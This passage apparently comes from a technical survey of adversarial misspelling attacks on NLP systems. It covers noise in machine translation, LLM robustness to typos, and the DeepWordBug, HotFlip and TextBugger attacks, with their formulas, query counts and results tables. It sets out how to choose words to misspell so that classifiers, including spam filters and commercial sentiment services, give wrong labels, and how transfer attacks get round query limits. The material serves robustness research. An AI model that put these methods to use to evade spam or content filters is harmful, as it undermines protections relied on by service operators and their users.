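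Natural errors also lowered the scores of Google Translate, a commercial system, from 43.3 to 16.7 for French, from 38.7 to 18.6 for German and from 26.5 to 12.3 for Czech. Running a spell checker first recovered only part of the loss in French and German. Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated the noise tests with their own charCNN model. For French, it scored 37.5 on clean text, 19.2 with natural errors, 12.1 with keyboard slips and 4.8 with full scrambles. Its clean score is lower than Belinkov and Bisk's and its noisy scores are somewhat higher, but the three kinds of noise rank in the same order by how much they lower the score.

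The three systems failed in different ways that BLEU does not show. Belinkov and Bisk gave them a scrambled German version of a popular internet text about scrambled words, which a native speaker translated without trouble. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words unchanged. The charCNN system wrote about "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". Char2char produced a nearly grammatical sentence in which Cambridge University is one of the most important features of Cambridge University. Fluent nonsense on a plausible topic is more dangerous than copied words for someone who cannot read the original, because copied words at least show that something went wrong.

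Belinkov and Bisk also tried to remove the dependence on letter order altogether. Their meanChar model represents a word of $n$ letters by the average of the letters' vectors,

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

so "noise" and "iones" have exactly the same vector. This makes the model immune to scrambling. It scored 34.26 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, compared with 42.54 and 1.71 for charCNN. The price is the eight points it loses on clean text, and it gains nothing against other errors. With keyboard slips it scored 4.27 and with natural errors 12.58, both below charCNN. In Czech it reached only 3.73 even on clean text, possibly because Czech packs so much grammar into word endings. An average of letters cannot tell an ending from the rest of the word.

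### Attacks on one word of a translation

In 2017, Facebook's translation system rendered an Arabic phrase for "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The error was accidental, and Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute it to the system confusing the word with another that differs by one character. They cite the case as a reason to ask whether an attacker could deliberately cause a particular mistranslation, which random noise cannot test.

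Their attack is white-box. The model receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that stands for that character. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ moves the 1, and the gradient of the model's error $J$ gives an estimate of the effect:

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One run of the model and one gradient computation give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. Similar estimates cover insertions, deletions and swaps. The estimates are rough (their rank correlation with the true effects was 0.61 on the German test set) but good enough to find promising edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues excluded edits that produce another word in the vocabulary, because these can change what the correct translation is. If an attacker changes "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), for example, a translation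 with "naked" in it is correct.

When the only goal is to lower BLEU, choosing the most harmful edits has little advantage over editing at random. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the two approaches by making one edit in every word. For French, chosen flips lowered the score to 4.27 and random flips to 6.98. For German, chosen swaps lowered it to 4.94, slightly higher than the 4.74 after random swaps. A model trained on clean text is so fragile that random edits to every word already bring its score close to zero. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that attacks on such a fragile model should have a more specific goal.

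One such goal is to make a single word disappear from the translation and leave the rest alone. Let $T$ be the original translation, $T_p$ the same translation with an unknown token in place of the target word, and $T_{adv}$ the translation after the attack. The attack counts as a success if

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha$$

where a higher $\alpha$ allows less damage to the rest of the sentence. Here the gradients made a large difference. In the cases where the word did disappear, the white-box attack had changed between 1.5 and 1.9 characters on average, depending on the language, while random edits needed between 5.3 and 7.7. The white-box attack also used about a quarter as many queries, roughly 1,200 to 2,300 instead of 6,100 to 8,900. These character counts ignore what happened to the rest of the translation. In one example, changing "verdammt" to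 "öberdammt" removed the swear word "damn" but also rewrote the end of the sentence.

Replacing a word with one of the attacker's choice succeeded much less often than the first attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly aimed for the word that the model rated second most likely. When they aimed for the hundredth most likely word instead, they succeeded less than a tenth as often. One successful attack misspelled "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut", which changed a man's profession in the translation from therapist to psychopath. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the attack had to replace "Wettbewerb" with "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no German reader would recognise. The attack could change up to 20% of the characters in a text, and all of those changes could be in one word.

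An attacker can destroy a chosen part of the meaning by changing one or two characters, but has little control over what replaces it. This method also needs the model's gradients, which a translation service does not give its users. Without gradients, the random version needed thousands of queries.

### Translation models since 2022

For several years, most work on the subject started from the finding that translation models break on misspelled input. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, checked whether it was still true. They compared four kinds of model on translation between English and German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions:

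- OPUS, a family of transformers with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on one language pair
- NLLB, a translation model for 202 languages with 3.3 billion parameters
- Tower, a large language model with 7 billion parameters and additional training for translation
- GPT-3.5, a commercial language model from OpenAI of undisclosed size

They misspelled between 10% and 100% of the words in each test text and scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with the source and a reference. COMET received the clean source, so the typos could not confuse the scoring. For each model and type of typo, they then fitted a straight line

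$$\text{change in COMET} \approx s \cdot q$$

where $q$ is the proportion of misspelled words. The slope $s$ estimates how many points the model would lose if every word had a typo. The table gives the clean scores and the slopes for German to English, the direction that the earlier studies also tested.

| | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 88.2 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
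| Slope, swap | −65.8 | −18.2 | −28.5 | −4.4 |
| Slope, deleted letter | −54.2 | −16.5 | −19.3 | −6.6 |
| Slope, doubled letter | −35.2 | −4.0 | −4.1 | −1.4 |
| Slope, keyboard slip | −64.5 | −20.2 | −29.5 | −9.2 |

On clean text, the four models score almost equally. With a character swap in one word out of ten, OPUS would lose about 6.6 COMET points and GPT-3.5 about 0.4. COMET points do not convert into BLEU points, so these numbers don't directly measure progress since 2017. But OPUS provides a link to the earlier studies because it is a conventional model for a single language pair, and its quality still drops sharply on noisy text.

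The move from recurrent networks to transformers cannot by itself explain the improvement, because OPUS is a transformer and still did badly. Deliberate training on typos does not explain it for NLLB and Tower either, because their developers used no such technique. Peters and Martins tested two other likely explanations, model size and the number of languages, by repeating the swap test with three more models. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters handled swaps nearly as well as the larger one. M2M, another multilingual model, has 1.2 billion parameters and did almost as badly as OPUS. The smallest NLLB version, with 600 million parameters, fell in between.

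Keyboard slips also made OPUS's tokenizer fragment English words more than NLLB's, raising the average number of pieces per word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB. But GPT-3.5 was far more robust than Tower, even though their tokenizers split misspelled English about equally. For Korean, swaps changed Tower's fragments much less than NLLB's, yet Tower lost slightly more quality when translating into English.

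The most likely remaining explanation is the training data. Large collections of web text contain many misspelled words, and a model has to learn what these words stand for to predict the text well. Peters and Martins do not test this and leave the question open. Zhuo and colleagues and others used questions and mathematics problems to study how language models rebuild damaged words internally. This ability presumably helps in translation as well.

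The models rank in the same order on real social media text, but the differences between them are smaller. On Reddit posts translated from English to French, OPUS scored 77.5, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. Only about 2.2% of the English words in these posts are misspelled. If each of those errors were as harmful as a swap, they would lower OPUS's score by about 1.5 points, so slang and other features of informal writing probably account for a good part of its deficit.

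Peters and Martins therefore also used tweets that annotators had cleaned up by hand, and translated both versions of each tweet. Between 7% and 9% of the words differed. There were no reference translations, so a second neural network estimated the quality from the source and the output alone. OPUS scored 2.8 to 6.5 points lower on the uncleaned tweets, depending on the languages, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.7 to 1.3 points lower.

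Researchers had regretted that no collection combined original noisy sentences, cleaned versions and reference translations. RoCS-MT, first presented at a translation conference in 2023, has all three. *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025) describes the current version, which contains English Reddit posts, manual corrections, labels for each non-standard passage and reference translations in five languages. Researchers can use it to measure how much real errors harm translation, without inserting artificial ones.

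### Where typos still cause bad translations

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test. It covers 12 languages, five tasks including translation, and 18 open language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The typos follow each language's keyboard layout, so a wrong letter comes from a neighbouring key, and two letters swap places only if different hands type them. The first letter of each word and all numbers stay unchanged. Human judges found 10 out of 15 English sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 with random typos.

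Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of error at equal rates in a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, averaging the results over English, German, French and Hindi. With one typo for every ten words, the translation score was about 35 for all three. With seven, it was 29.7 for keyboard typos, 24.2 for random typos and 22.5 for recorded corrections from Wikipedia. Human errors were thus the most harmful kind, whereas they were the mildest in Belinkov and Bisk, which used unequal error rates. However, some of the Wikipedia corrections replace a word with one of a different meaning, and no model could be expected to undo those.

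Typos in English source text hurt the models' translations less than typos in other languages did. The difference was largest for languages with less training data and their own scripts, such as Armenian and Georgian. GPT-3.5 had a similar weakness in the earlier study, where its slope for swaps was −4.8 from English to Korean but −20.9 from Korean to English. Less training text in a language presumably also means fewer examples of its misspellings.

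These losses occurred even though each prompt included three sample translations showing how to handle misspelled text. Their source sentences had typos at the same rate as the test sentence, but their translations were correct. More examples did not reduce the loss across the five tasks.

All these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results probably understate what the leading commercial systems can do. With one typo for every ten words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score, averaged over all tasks, while the largest lost 3.7%. Larger size did not always help, since the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

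Small specialised models remain in use for languages with little data, and they can be as fragile as the older systems. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) describes models for ancient manuscripts, in which letters may be missing or hard to read. The test noise deletes 2% of the characters, swaps 2% and replaces 10% with similar-looking ones, which is enough to alter more than half of all six-letter words. Models trained with little or no noise lost around 20% of their scores on average, and one lost 53% on one measure. By contrast, *Lius* (2026) gives an example in which a model that translates Indonesian into Kupang Malay correctly handles "emudian", a misspelling of "kemudian" ("then"), though a few examples do not establish how often this works.

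Deliberately replacing letters with characters from other alphabets is a separate problem from typing errors. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* that language models perform substantially worse on such text. They attribute this mainly to tokenizers, which lack suitable units for words that mix alphabets, and propose a model that takes images of words as input instead of tokens.

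Informal language can also cause translation errors when nothing is misspelled. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) gives the example of a complaint about a disappointing event. A model translated the formal version into Japanese correctly but lost the slang and tone of the social media version.

With user-written text, the correct translation is no longer obvious. Heigold and colleagues could decide that a translation should restore the intended words, because their noise carried no meaning. But a writer who stretches a word to "sooooo" has misspelled it on purpose. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) compared the instructions for human translators behind four collections of user-written text and found that they differ on such cases. Depending on the collection, a translator may have to normalise a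 non-standard expression, copy it, find an equivalent, leave it out or censor it. A system that normalises everything it translates could therefore score well on one collection and poorly on another.

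## Choosing which words to misspell: DeepWordBug

A classifier is an easier target than a translation system. It has only a few possible outputs, and if it also returns a confidence value, an attacker can tell after each trial edit whether the text has moved closer to a wrong label. Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug relies on these values. It first scores each word by its contribution to the classifier's answer, then misspells words, starting with the highest-scoring, until it reaches its edit limit.

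DeepWordBug ranks words to reduce the number of queries it needs. If each word of a six-word review had just four possible misspellings, there would be $5^6 - 1 = 15{,}624$ altered versions of the review. DeepWordBug needs only about one query per word, because it scores each word separately and doesn't revise the ranking once it starts editing.

### Scoring the words

Let $F$ be the classifier's confidence in the label that it gives to the original text $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A black-box attacker has no gradient to estimate how much each word adds to this confidence, so the replace-one score measures it directly:

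$$\text{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, u, x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

Here $u$ is the unknown token. An outsider cannot type this token into a service, but a nonsense string has the same effect on a word-based model.

Two more scores suit recurrent networks, which process a text in order. The temporal head score compares the text up to and including a word with the text that stops just before it:

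$$\text{THS}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_i) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This ignores everything after the word, so the temporal tail score makes the same comparison from the other side:

$$\text{TTS}(x_i) = F(x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_{i+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

The combined score is $\text{CS}(x_i) = \text{THS}(x_i) + \lambda\,\text{TTS}(x_i)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the tail score.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the scores with the review "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". The table shows the scores for this review, calculated from invented confidence values for the label "positive". The confidence is 0.96 for the full review and 0.50 for an empty text.

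| Word | $F$ with the word replaced | Replace-one | $F$ up to the word | Head | $F$ from the word on | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| is | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| definitely | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| my | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| favorite | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
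| restaurant | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

All three scores rank "favorite" first. An attacker limited to two edits and using the replace-one score would misspell "favorite" and "definitely", and might submit "This is definotely my favprite restaurant". With the tail score, the attacker would misspell "favorite" and "restaurant" instead.

The replace-one score takes seven queries here, one for the original review and one for each replaced word. The combined score takes eleven, because it needs six beginnings and six endings of the review, and the full text counts as both. Scoring the empty text would add a twelfth. Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can produce all the head scores in one run, since it computes a state after every word. But an outside service does not return these intermediate states, and the shortcut also fails for a bidirectional network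 like the one in their experiments, since half of it starts from the last word. OpenAttack, a toolkit with its own version of DeepWordBug, therefore submits every beginning and ending separately. Its code also sorts all scores from lowest to highest. This works for its version of replace-one, which records the confidence that remains, so the most important word has the lowest score. With the head, tail and combined scores, however, it misspells the least important words first.

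A ranking of single words can miss words that matter jointly. If a review calls a restaurant both "superb" and "wonderful", replacing either one leaves the other in place, so both may get low replace-one scores even though together they determine the label. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared a fixed ranking with trying every word again after each edit, using attacks that replace words with related words rather than misspelling them. Against BERT, an early transformer, on short film reviews, trying every word again raised the success rate from 53.6% to 78.6% in one setting and the number of queries per successful attack from 58 to 214. The fixed ranking is a good choice for long texts, because against an LSTM on the longer Yelp reviews, trying every word again raised the success rate only from 95.2% to 98.2%, while the queries rose from 222 to 2,611.

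### Accuracy after 30 edits

The workshop version of the study covered two datasets. According to *SPW*, the project page of the research group QData, the attack lowered accuracy from 87% to about 26% on IMDB film reviews and from 99% to around 40% on Enron emails. The extended version uses a larger Enron set and replaces IMDB with seven much bigger collections. These include AG's News, for sorting news items into four topics, and Amazon Polarity, for separating positive from negative product reviews.

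Gao and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM that takes words and a nine-layer convolutional network that takes characters. They compared their four scores with two baselines, one that picks words at random and a white-box method that picks the words with the largest gradients. Every method edited the text by replacing letters, so the differences in results come only from which words or characters each method chose.

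The table gives the accuracy on two of the datasets and the mean loss over all eight. The loss is relative, so a drop from 90% to 45% counts as a 50% loss.

| Choice of words or characters | LSTM, AG's News | LSTM, Amazon Polarity | LSTM, mean loss | CNN, AG's News | CNN, Amazon Polarity | CNN, mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5% | 95.5% | – | 90.0% | 95.2% | – |
| Random | 89.3% | 93.9% | 6.8% | 82.4% | 93.4% | 11.0% |
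| Gradient | 48.5% | 86.9% | 21.0% | 62.3% | 84.3% | 22.1% |
| Replace-one | 36.1% | 40.7% | 63.0% | 30.8% | 46.4% | 48.6% |
| Head | 42.5% | 58.5% | 44.4% | 74.1% | 91.6% | 11.1% |
| Tail | 21.3% | 42.6% | 68.1% | 58.6% | 70.9% | 31.8% |
| Combined | 24.8% | 36.2% | 64.4% | 60.4% | 73.5% | 30.4% |

The mean loss given here for the gradient baseline on the LSTM is 21.0%, not the 16.5% that Gao and colleagues published. They list the baseline's loss on AG's News as 10.13%, but a fall from 90.5% to 48.5% is a loss of 46%. The next row, for a different dataset, also has 10.13%, so this is probably a copying error. Using 46% raises the mean to 21.0%. The baseline is still far behind all four scores, but the gap is smaller than in the paper.

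The headline results use the best score for each model, which is the tail score for the LSTM and replace-one for the character CNN. An attacker who does not know the type of model would do best with replace-one, because it comes close to the tail score on the LSTM and is clearly the best on the CNN. The head score does no better than random choice on the CNN, probably because adding one character to the end of a cut-off text rarely completes a pattern the network detects, so most characters score near zero. Even replace-one works unevenly on the CNN, which loses 66% of its accuracy on AG's News but only 24% on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, and 20% on Enron.

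Some accuracies fall below chance. On Amazon Polarity, where guessing would get 50% of the reviews right, the LSTM gets only 36.2% right after the attack with the combined score. The attack removes the words that support the correct label and leaves those that support the wrong one, so it can push accuracy below the roughly 50% that a loss of information alone should produce. For example, a mostly positive review may contain "slow" and "expensive", and after the attack these may be the only informative words the classifier still recognises.

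Gao and colleagues attribute the gradient baseline's weakness to the gradient itself, which they consider a poor measure of a word's importance. But their baseline uses only the gradient's size, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small shift of the word's vector in the worst direction. A misspelling replaces the whole vector with that of the unknown token, which may shift it in a harmless direction.

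Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients much more effectively on AG's News. They estimated the effect of each specific character replacement, as Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou did for translation, and searched for edits that work well together. They fooled a character-based classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when they required 90% confidence in the wrong label. When they required only 50% confidence, they changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a different, capital letter moved a story about a South African township from World to Science and Technology. They attacked a different classifier from Gao and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Yoo and colleagues also found that ranking words by gradient sometimes works as well as ranking them with the unknown token. In one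 test on Yelp reviews, both methods had a success rate of 49.3%. DeepWordBug therefore beats one simple use of gradients, but this does not show that black-box attacks are stronger than white-box ones.

### How much the budget explains

Thirty edits cover about 16% of the words in an average Enron email, 23% in a Yelp review, 36% in an Amazon review, 55% in a DBPedia entry and 74% in an AG's News item. Half of the AG's News items have 40 words or fewer. When a text has fewer words than the edit budget, the published program misspells every word, according to DeepWordBug's documentation. The AG's News result is therefore weak evidence that small changes fool the classifier. The Yelp results are better evidence, since choosing words by the tail score lowers accuracy on positive and negative reviews from 95.9% to 34.5% while altering less than a quarter of the words.

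The character CNN's input changes less, because each edit alters one character and leaves the rest of the word intact. The exact proportion changed is unclear for AG's News. Gao and colleagues list an average length of 603 characters, but 41 words would need to average nearly 15 characters each to reach that length. At a more typical six characters per word, including the space, an item would have about 244 characters, and the attack would change 12% of them.

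The random baseline on AG's News is puzzling. If an attacker picks 30 out of 41 words at random, each word has a 73% chance of being misspelled, so most of the informative words should be misspelled under any ranking. Yet the random edits lower the LSTM's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, while edits chosen by the tail score lower it by 69. Perhaps a news item contains so many words typical of its topic that the quarter left intact is enough to classify it. Or the random baseline may have altered fewer words than the budget allowed, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of ranking.

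In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, the order in which words were attacked mattered less. They compared ranking by the unknown token with a random order and let both attacks continue until the label changed or no words were left. Against an LSTM on Yelp reviews, ranking raised the success rate from 47.4% to 49.3% with one source of related words and from 88.3% to 95.2% with another. The largest gain was against BERT, from 72.3% to 92.3%. But their random attack was stronger than that of Gao and colleagues, because it tried several replacements for each word and kept the most harmful one. An attacker with unlimited edits can also make up for a bad order by changing more words, so a good ranking matters most when edits are limited.

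Later work leaves little doubt that a few well-placed errors can be enough to mislead a model. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, found that typos in informative words harmed BERT more than typos in other words. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, lowered BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8% with a single character edit per review. They tried every edit their rules allowed until the label changed, instead of ranking the words first. This takes many queries. The word "definitely" alone has nine places to insert any of 26 letters, which makes 234 insertions to try before any deletions or swaps. DeepWordBug would use one query on the word and then misspell it at random.

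Pruthi and colleagues also found that models based on characters or word fragments were more vulnerable than word-based ones. An attacker who has tried one misspelling of a word against a word-based model has in effect tried nearly all of them, whereas each misspelling is a new chance to fool a character model. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that in their character-based classifier, the word with the vector closest to that of "loral", a misspelling of "local", was "moral". Both results are consistent with the character CNN's lower losses in the table, because an attacker who edits at random cannot take advantage of the additional options, and 30 changed characters are a smaller disturbance than 30 unknown words.

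The versions of DeepWordBug in the TextAttack and OpenAttack toolkits differ from the original 2018 attack, so their success rates are little evidence of how well the original works. TextAttack, which comes from the same research group, keeps the edit distance limit of 30 but tries all four kinds of edit on each word and uses the most effective. It leaves common function words unchanged. Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to run a ranked search that stops as soon as the label changes. OpenAttack's version changes at most five words by default and uses look-alike characters.

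### The unknown token as a sign of spam

Random misspellings reduced the LSTM's accuracy much more on Enron than on any other dataset. Accuracy there fell from 96.4% to 67.8%, a relative loss of 30%, even though the edits covered the smallest share of the text. Enron accounts for more than half of the random baseline's mean loss, which would be 3.6% without it.

The replace-one score relies on the unknown token being neutral, so that replacing a word only removes information. In the Enron emails, however, 70% of the token's occurrences are in spam. Pruthi and colleagues note that spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters, which may be one reason. An LSTM trained on these emails can learn that unknown tokens are a sign of spam, and each misspelling then adds evidence for spam as well as removing a word.

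An example from Gao and colleagues shows both effects. In an email, an employee asks whether anyone objects to mapping the East Texas gas system to a different price curve. The LSTM gives the original email a spam score of 0.00, although it already receives the words "objection", "mapping" and "opposed" as unknown tokens. The altered version, which starts "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an" and has hardly a content word intact, gets a spam score of 1.00.

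A spammer wants the opposite error, in which the model labels spam as legitimate. The bias makes this harder, because each misspelling makes an email look more like spam, and accuracy over both classes together doesn't show how often each error occurs. A rough calculation shows that the attack still works in this direction. With the tail score, overall accuracy on Enron falls to 25.8%. If the two classes are equally large and the LSTM mislabels every legitimate email, it must label 51.6% of the spam correctly to reach that figure, so the other 48% gets through. If it labels any legitimate emails correctly, even more spam gets through. In one printed example, the spam score of a loan advertisement falls from 1.00 to 0.14 after misspellings such as "nwes" and "thuosands".

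In the printed examples for the character CNN, the edits replace letters with spaces, which are common in both classes. This network lost 10.6% of its accuracy on Enron under random edits, about the same as its mean loss over all datasets. This fits the explanation that the unknown token's bias causes the LSTM's unusually large loss, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

In AG's News the unknown token has very little bias, so the attack must succeed there mainly by removing informative words. One could measure how much each effect contributes by replacing the chosen words with a common word that occurs equally often in all classes. Pruthi and colleagues use "a" as such a replacement in one version of their spelling defence.

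### Attacks that carry over to other classifiers

Gao and colleagues also tested whether texts altered to fool one model would fool others. They trained four versions of the word-based LSTM, which processed text in one or both directions and started from either random word vectors or GloVe, a set of pretrained vectors. When they tested one version on texts altered to fool another, accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

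This makes sense because the misspellings turn informative words into unknown tokens rather than exploiting fine details of one network, and words such as "favorite" are probably informative for any classifier trained on the same reviews. For the same reason, the size of the vocabulary and the kind of edit hardly matter. On a one-directional LSTM for AG's News, each of the four kinds of edit lowered accuracy from 88.5% to between 12% and 15%. A transfer test between the word-based LSTM and the character CNN would have been more demanding, because a character model does not turn a misspelled word into an unknown token.

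The altered texts also tend to produce confident errors. On Enron, the LSTM's confidence in the wrong label was above 0.9 for 90% of the altered texts it misclassified. Rejecting low-confidence predictions would therefore catch few of these errors. A spelling corrector and training on misspelled texts both restored much of the lost accuracy.

Transfer also weakens query limits as a defence. An attacker with similar training data can build a classifier, use it to rank the words, and send the outside service only the finished text. The attacker then needs only one query and doesn't need the service's confidence values.

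## Choosing the edit as well as the word: TextBugger on sentiment analysis

DeepWordBug carefully selects which words to change but misspells them at random. TextBugger, the attack by Li and colleagues, tries several edits on each selected word and keeps the most damaging one. To save queries, it looks for the important sentences in a text before scoring words.

### How the attack searches a review

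In a black-box attack, TextBugger splits the review into sentences and submits each one to the classifier separately. Li and colleagues reason that most sentences in a review state facts and only a few express the opinion. The attack drops every sentence that the classifier labels differently from the whole review, and sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence in the review's label.

It then scores the words of the top sentence by deleting them one at a time. If $F_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label $y$, the score of the word $w_j$ is

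$$C_{w_j} = F_y(w_1, \dots, w_m) - F_y(w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}, w_{j+1}, \dots, w_m)$$

DeepWordBug's replace-one score replaces the word with the unknown token instead of deleting it. Deletion avoids any bias attached to that token, such as its link with spam in the Enron emails. But deleting a word can also change the meaning of its neighbours, as when "not" is removed from "not funny". In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise a similar attack's deletion scores for this reason.

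TextBugger starts with the highest-scoring word and generates five candidates. For "foolish" they are "f oolish" (an inserted space), "folish" (a deleted letter), "fooilsh" (a swap), "fo0lish" (a look-alike character) and "silly" (a related word). The look-alike edit can also substitute a character from a neighbouring key. The attack submits the text once with each candidate and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. After each edit, it checks that the text is still above the similarity limit of 0.8 before it checks whether the label has changed. An edit that changes the label but lowers similarity too much counts as a failure, and the attack does not try a milder one.

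Suppose a review has 12 sentences of 18 words each, or 216 words in total. Scoring every word would take 217 queries, including one for the original review. TextBugger needs one query for the review, 12 for the sentences and 18 for the words of the top-ranked sentence, then five for each word it edits. If four edits in that sentence are enough, the total is 51. Li and colleagues say the number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the text. But the number of sentences grows in proportion to length, so longer reviews still need more queries, though the increase per added word is much smaller than when scoring every word.

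*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) tested a similar sentence-first search in an attack that replaces words with synonyms. The search looked for the sentence whose removal most lowered the classifier's confidence, instead of submitting each sentence alone. On IMDB reviews, this reduced the average number of queries per successful attack from 425 to 362 for DistilBERT, a small transformer, and from 593 to 428 for GPT-2. It saved no queries for Llama 3. The saving is smaller and less reliable than the calculation above suggests, probably in part because trying many synonyms also takes queries.

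With white-box access, TextBugger skips the sentences and ranks all words by the gradient:

$$C_{x_i} = \frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One gradient computation covers the whole text. Each word vector has 300 components, so each word has 300 derivatives, but Li and colleagues do not explain how they combine these into one score. The attack uses the gradient only to rank the words. To choose an edit, it runs the classifier on all five candidates, whereas HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each character replacement.

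### Four misspellings and a related word

Trying several misspellings can help because they may not all become the same unknown token. The classifiers that Li and colleagues trained use GloVe word vectors learned from 840 billion tokens of web text, a vocabulary that can include common typos. A swap may therefore produce a string with its own vector, while "fo0lish" probably does not have one. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why character replacements were the most frequent choice against IBM Watson and Facebook's fastText. Against Microsoft and Amazon, the attack mostly inserted spaces. The explanation is plausible but hard to check, because outsiders do not know the commercial services' vocabularies.

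The fifth edit replaces the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors. Li and colleagues had noticed that in some collections of word vectors "better" is a close neighbour of "worst", and swapping them would reverse the meaning of a review. They expected GloVe to avoid this. However, GloVe vectors are also based on which words appear near each other, and opposites often appear in similar sentences, so a replacement may still reverse the meaning.

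Because TextBugger can also replace whole words, later papers disagree on whether it is a character attack. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists it as character-level, while *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) lists it as a mixture of character-level and word-level. The second label is more accurate, but word replacement was among the edits the attack chose least often. Some replacements are just another form of the same word, such as "cliche" for "cliches" or "No" for "no". Character noise probably accounts for most of the successes, and a run without word replacement would show how much that edit adds.

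### Attacks on the study's own classifiers

Li and colleagues trained three sentiment classifiers for the white-box tests: a convolutional network, an LSTM, and a logistic regression (LR), which is a linear model without hidden layers. The table gives each attack's success rate and the share of words that TextBugger changed.

| Classifier and reviews | Clean accuracy | Random | FGSM | DeepFool | TextBugger | Words changed |
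|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR, IMDB | 82.1% | 2.7% | 41.1% | 30.0% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| CNN, IMDB | 89.4% | 1.3% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 90.7% | 0.8% | 31.5% | 26.3% | 86.7% | 6.9% |
| LR, Rotten Tomatoes | 73.7% | 2.1% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| CNN, Rotten Tomatoes | 78.1% | 1.5% | 25.7% | 28.5% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| LSTM, Rotten Tomatoes | 80.1% | 1.8% | 25.0% | 24.4% | 80.2% | 10.2% |

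FGSM and DeepFool are attacks on image classifiers that researchers had adapted to text. FGSM shifts all word vectors a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, and DeepFool searches for the shortest way across the boundary between two labels. Both then replace each shifted vector with the nearest real word. Image attacks can change every pixel slightly, but in text the nearest word may be the original or may lie in a different direction from the intended shift. This probably explains much of the lower success of FGSM and DeepFool.

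Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose important words, because random edits to 10% of the words change the label in at most 2.7% of cases. This comparison does not establish that by itself, because TextBugger also chooses the best edit for each word and checks the label as it goes. Yoo and colleagues tested an attack that took words in random order but also kept the most harmful replacement for each one, and it sometimes did nearly as well as an attack that ranked words by importance.

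Li and colleagues also conclude that the linear model is more vulnerable than the two networks, and the table supports this on both sets of reviews. The paper gives conflicting figures for which network is more vulnerable on Rotten Tomatoes. In the main results, the attack's success rate is 85.1% against the CNN and 80.2% against the LSTM, but the same rates appear as 82.1% and 88.2% in the transfer results. Each network's two figures differ in only one digit, so these may be misprints.

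### Ten outside systems

For the black-box tests, Li and colleagues attacked nine online services and fastText, a classifier that Facebook had trained on Amazon product reviews. These are the results on IMDB, with the average time needed to produce one altered review:

| System | Clean accuracy | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger changed | DeepWordBug time | TextBugger time |
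|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 266.7 s | 33.5 s |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 690.6 s | 99.3 s |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 182.1 s | 23.0 s |
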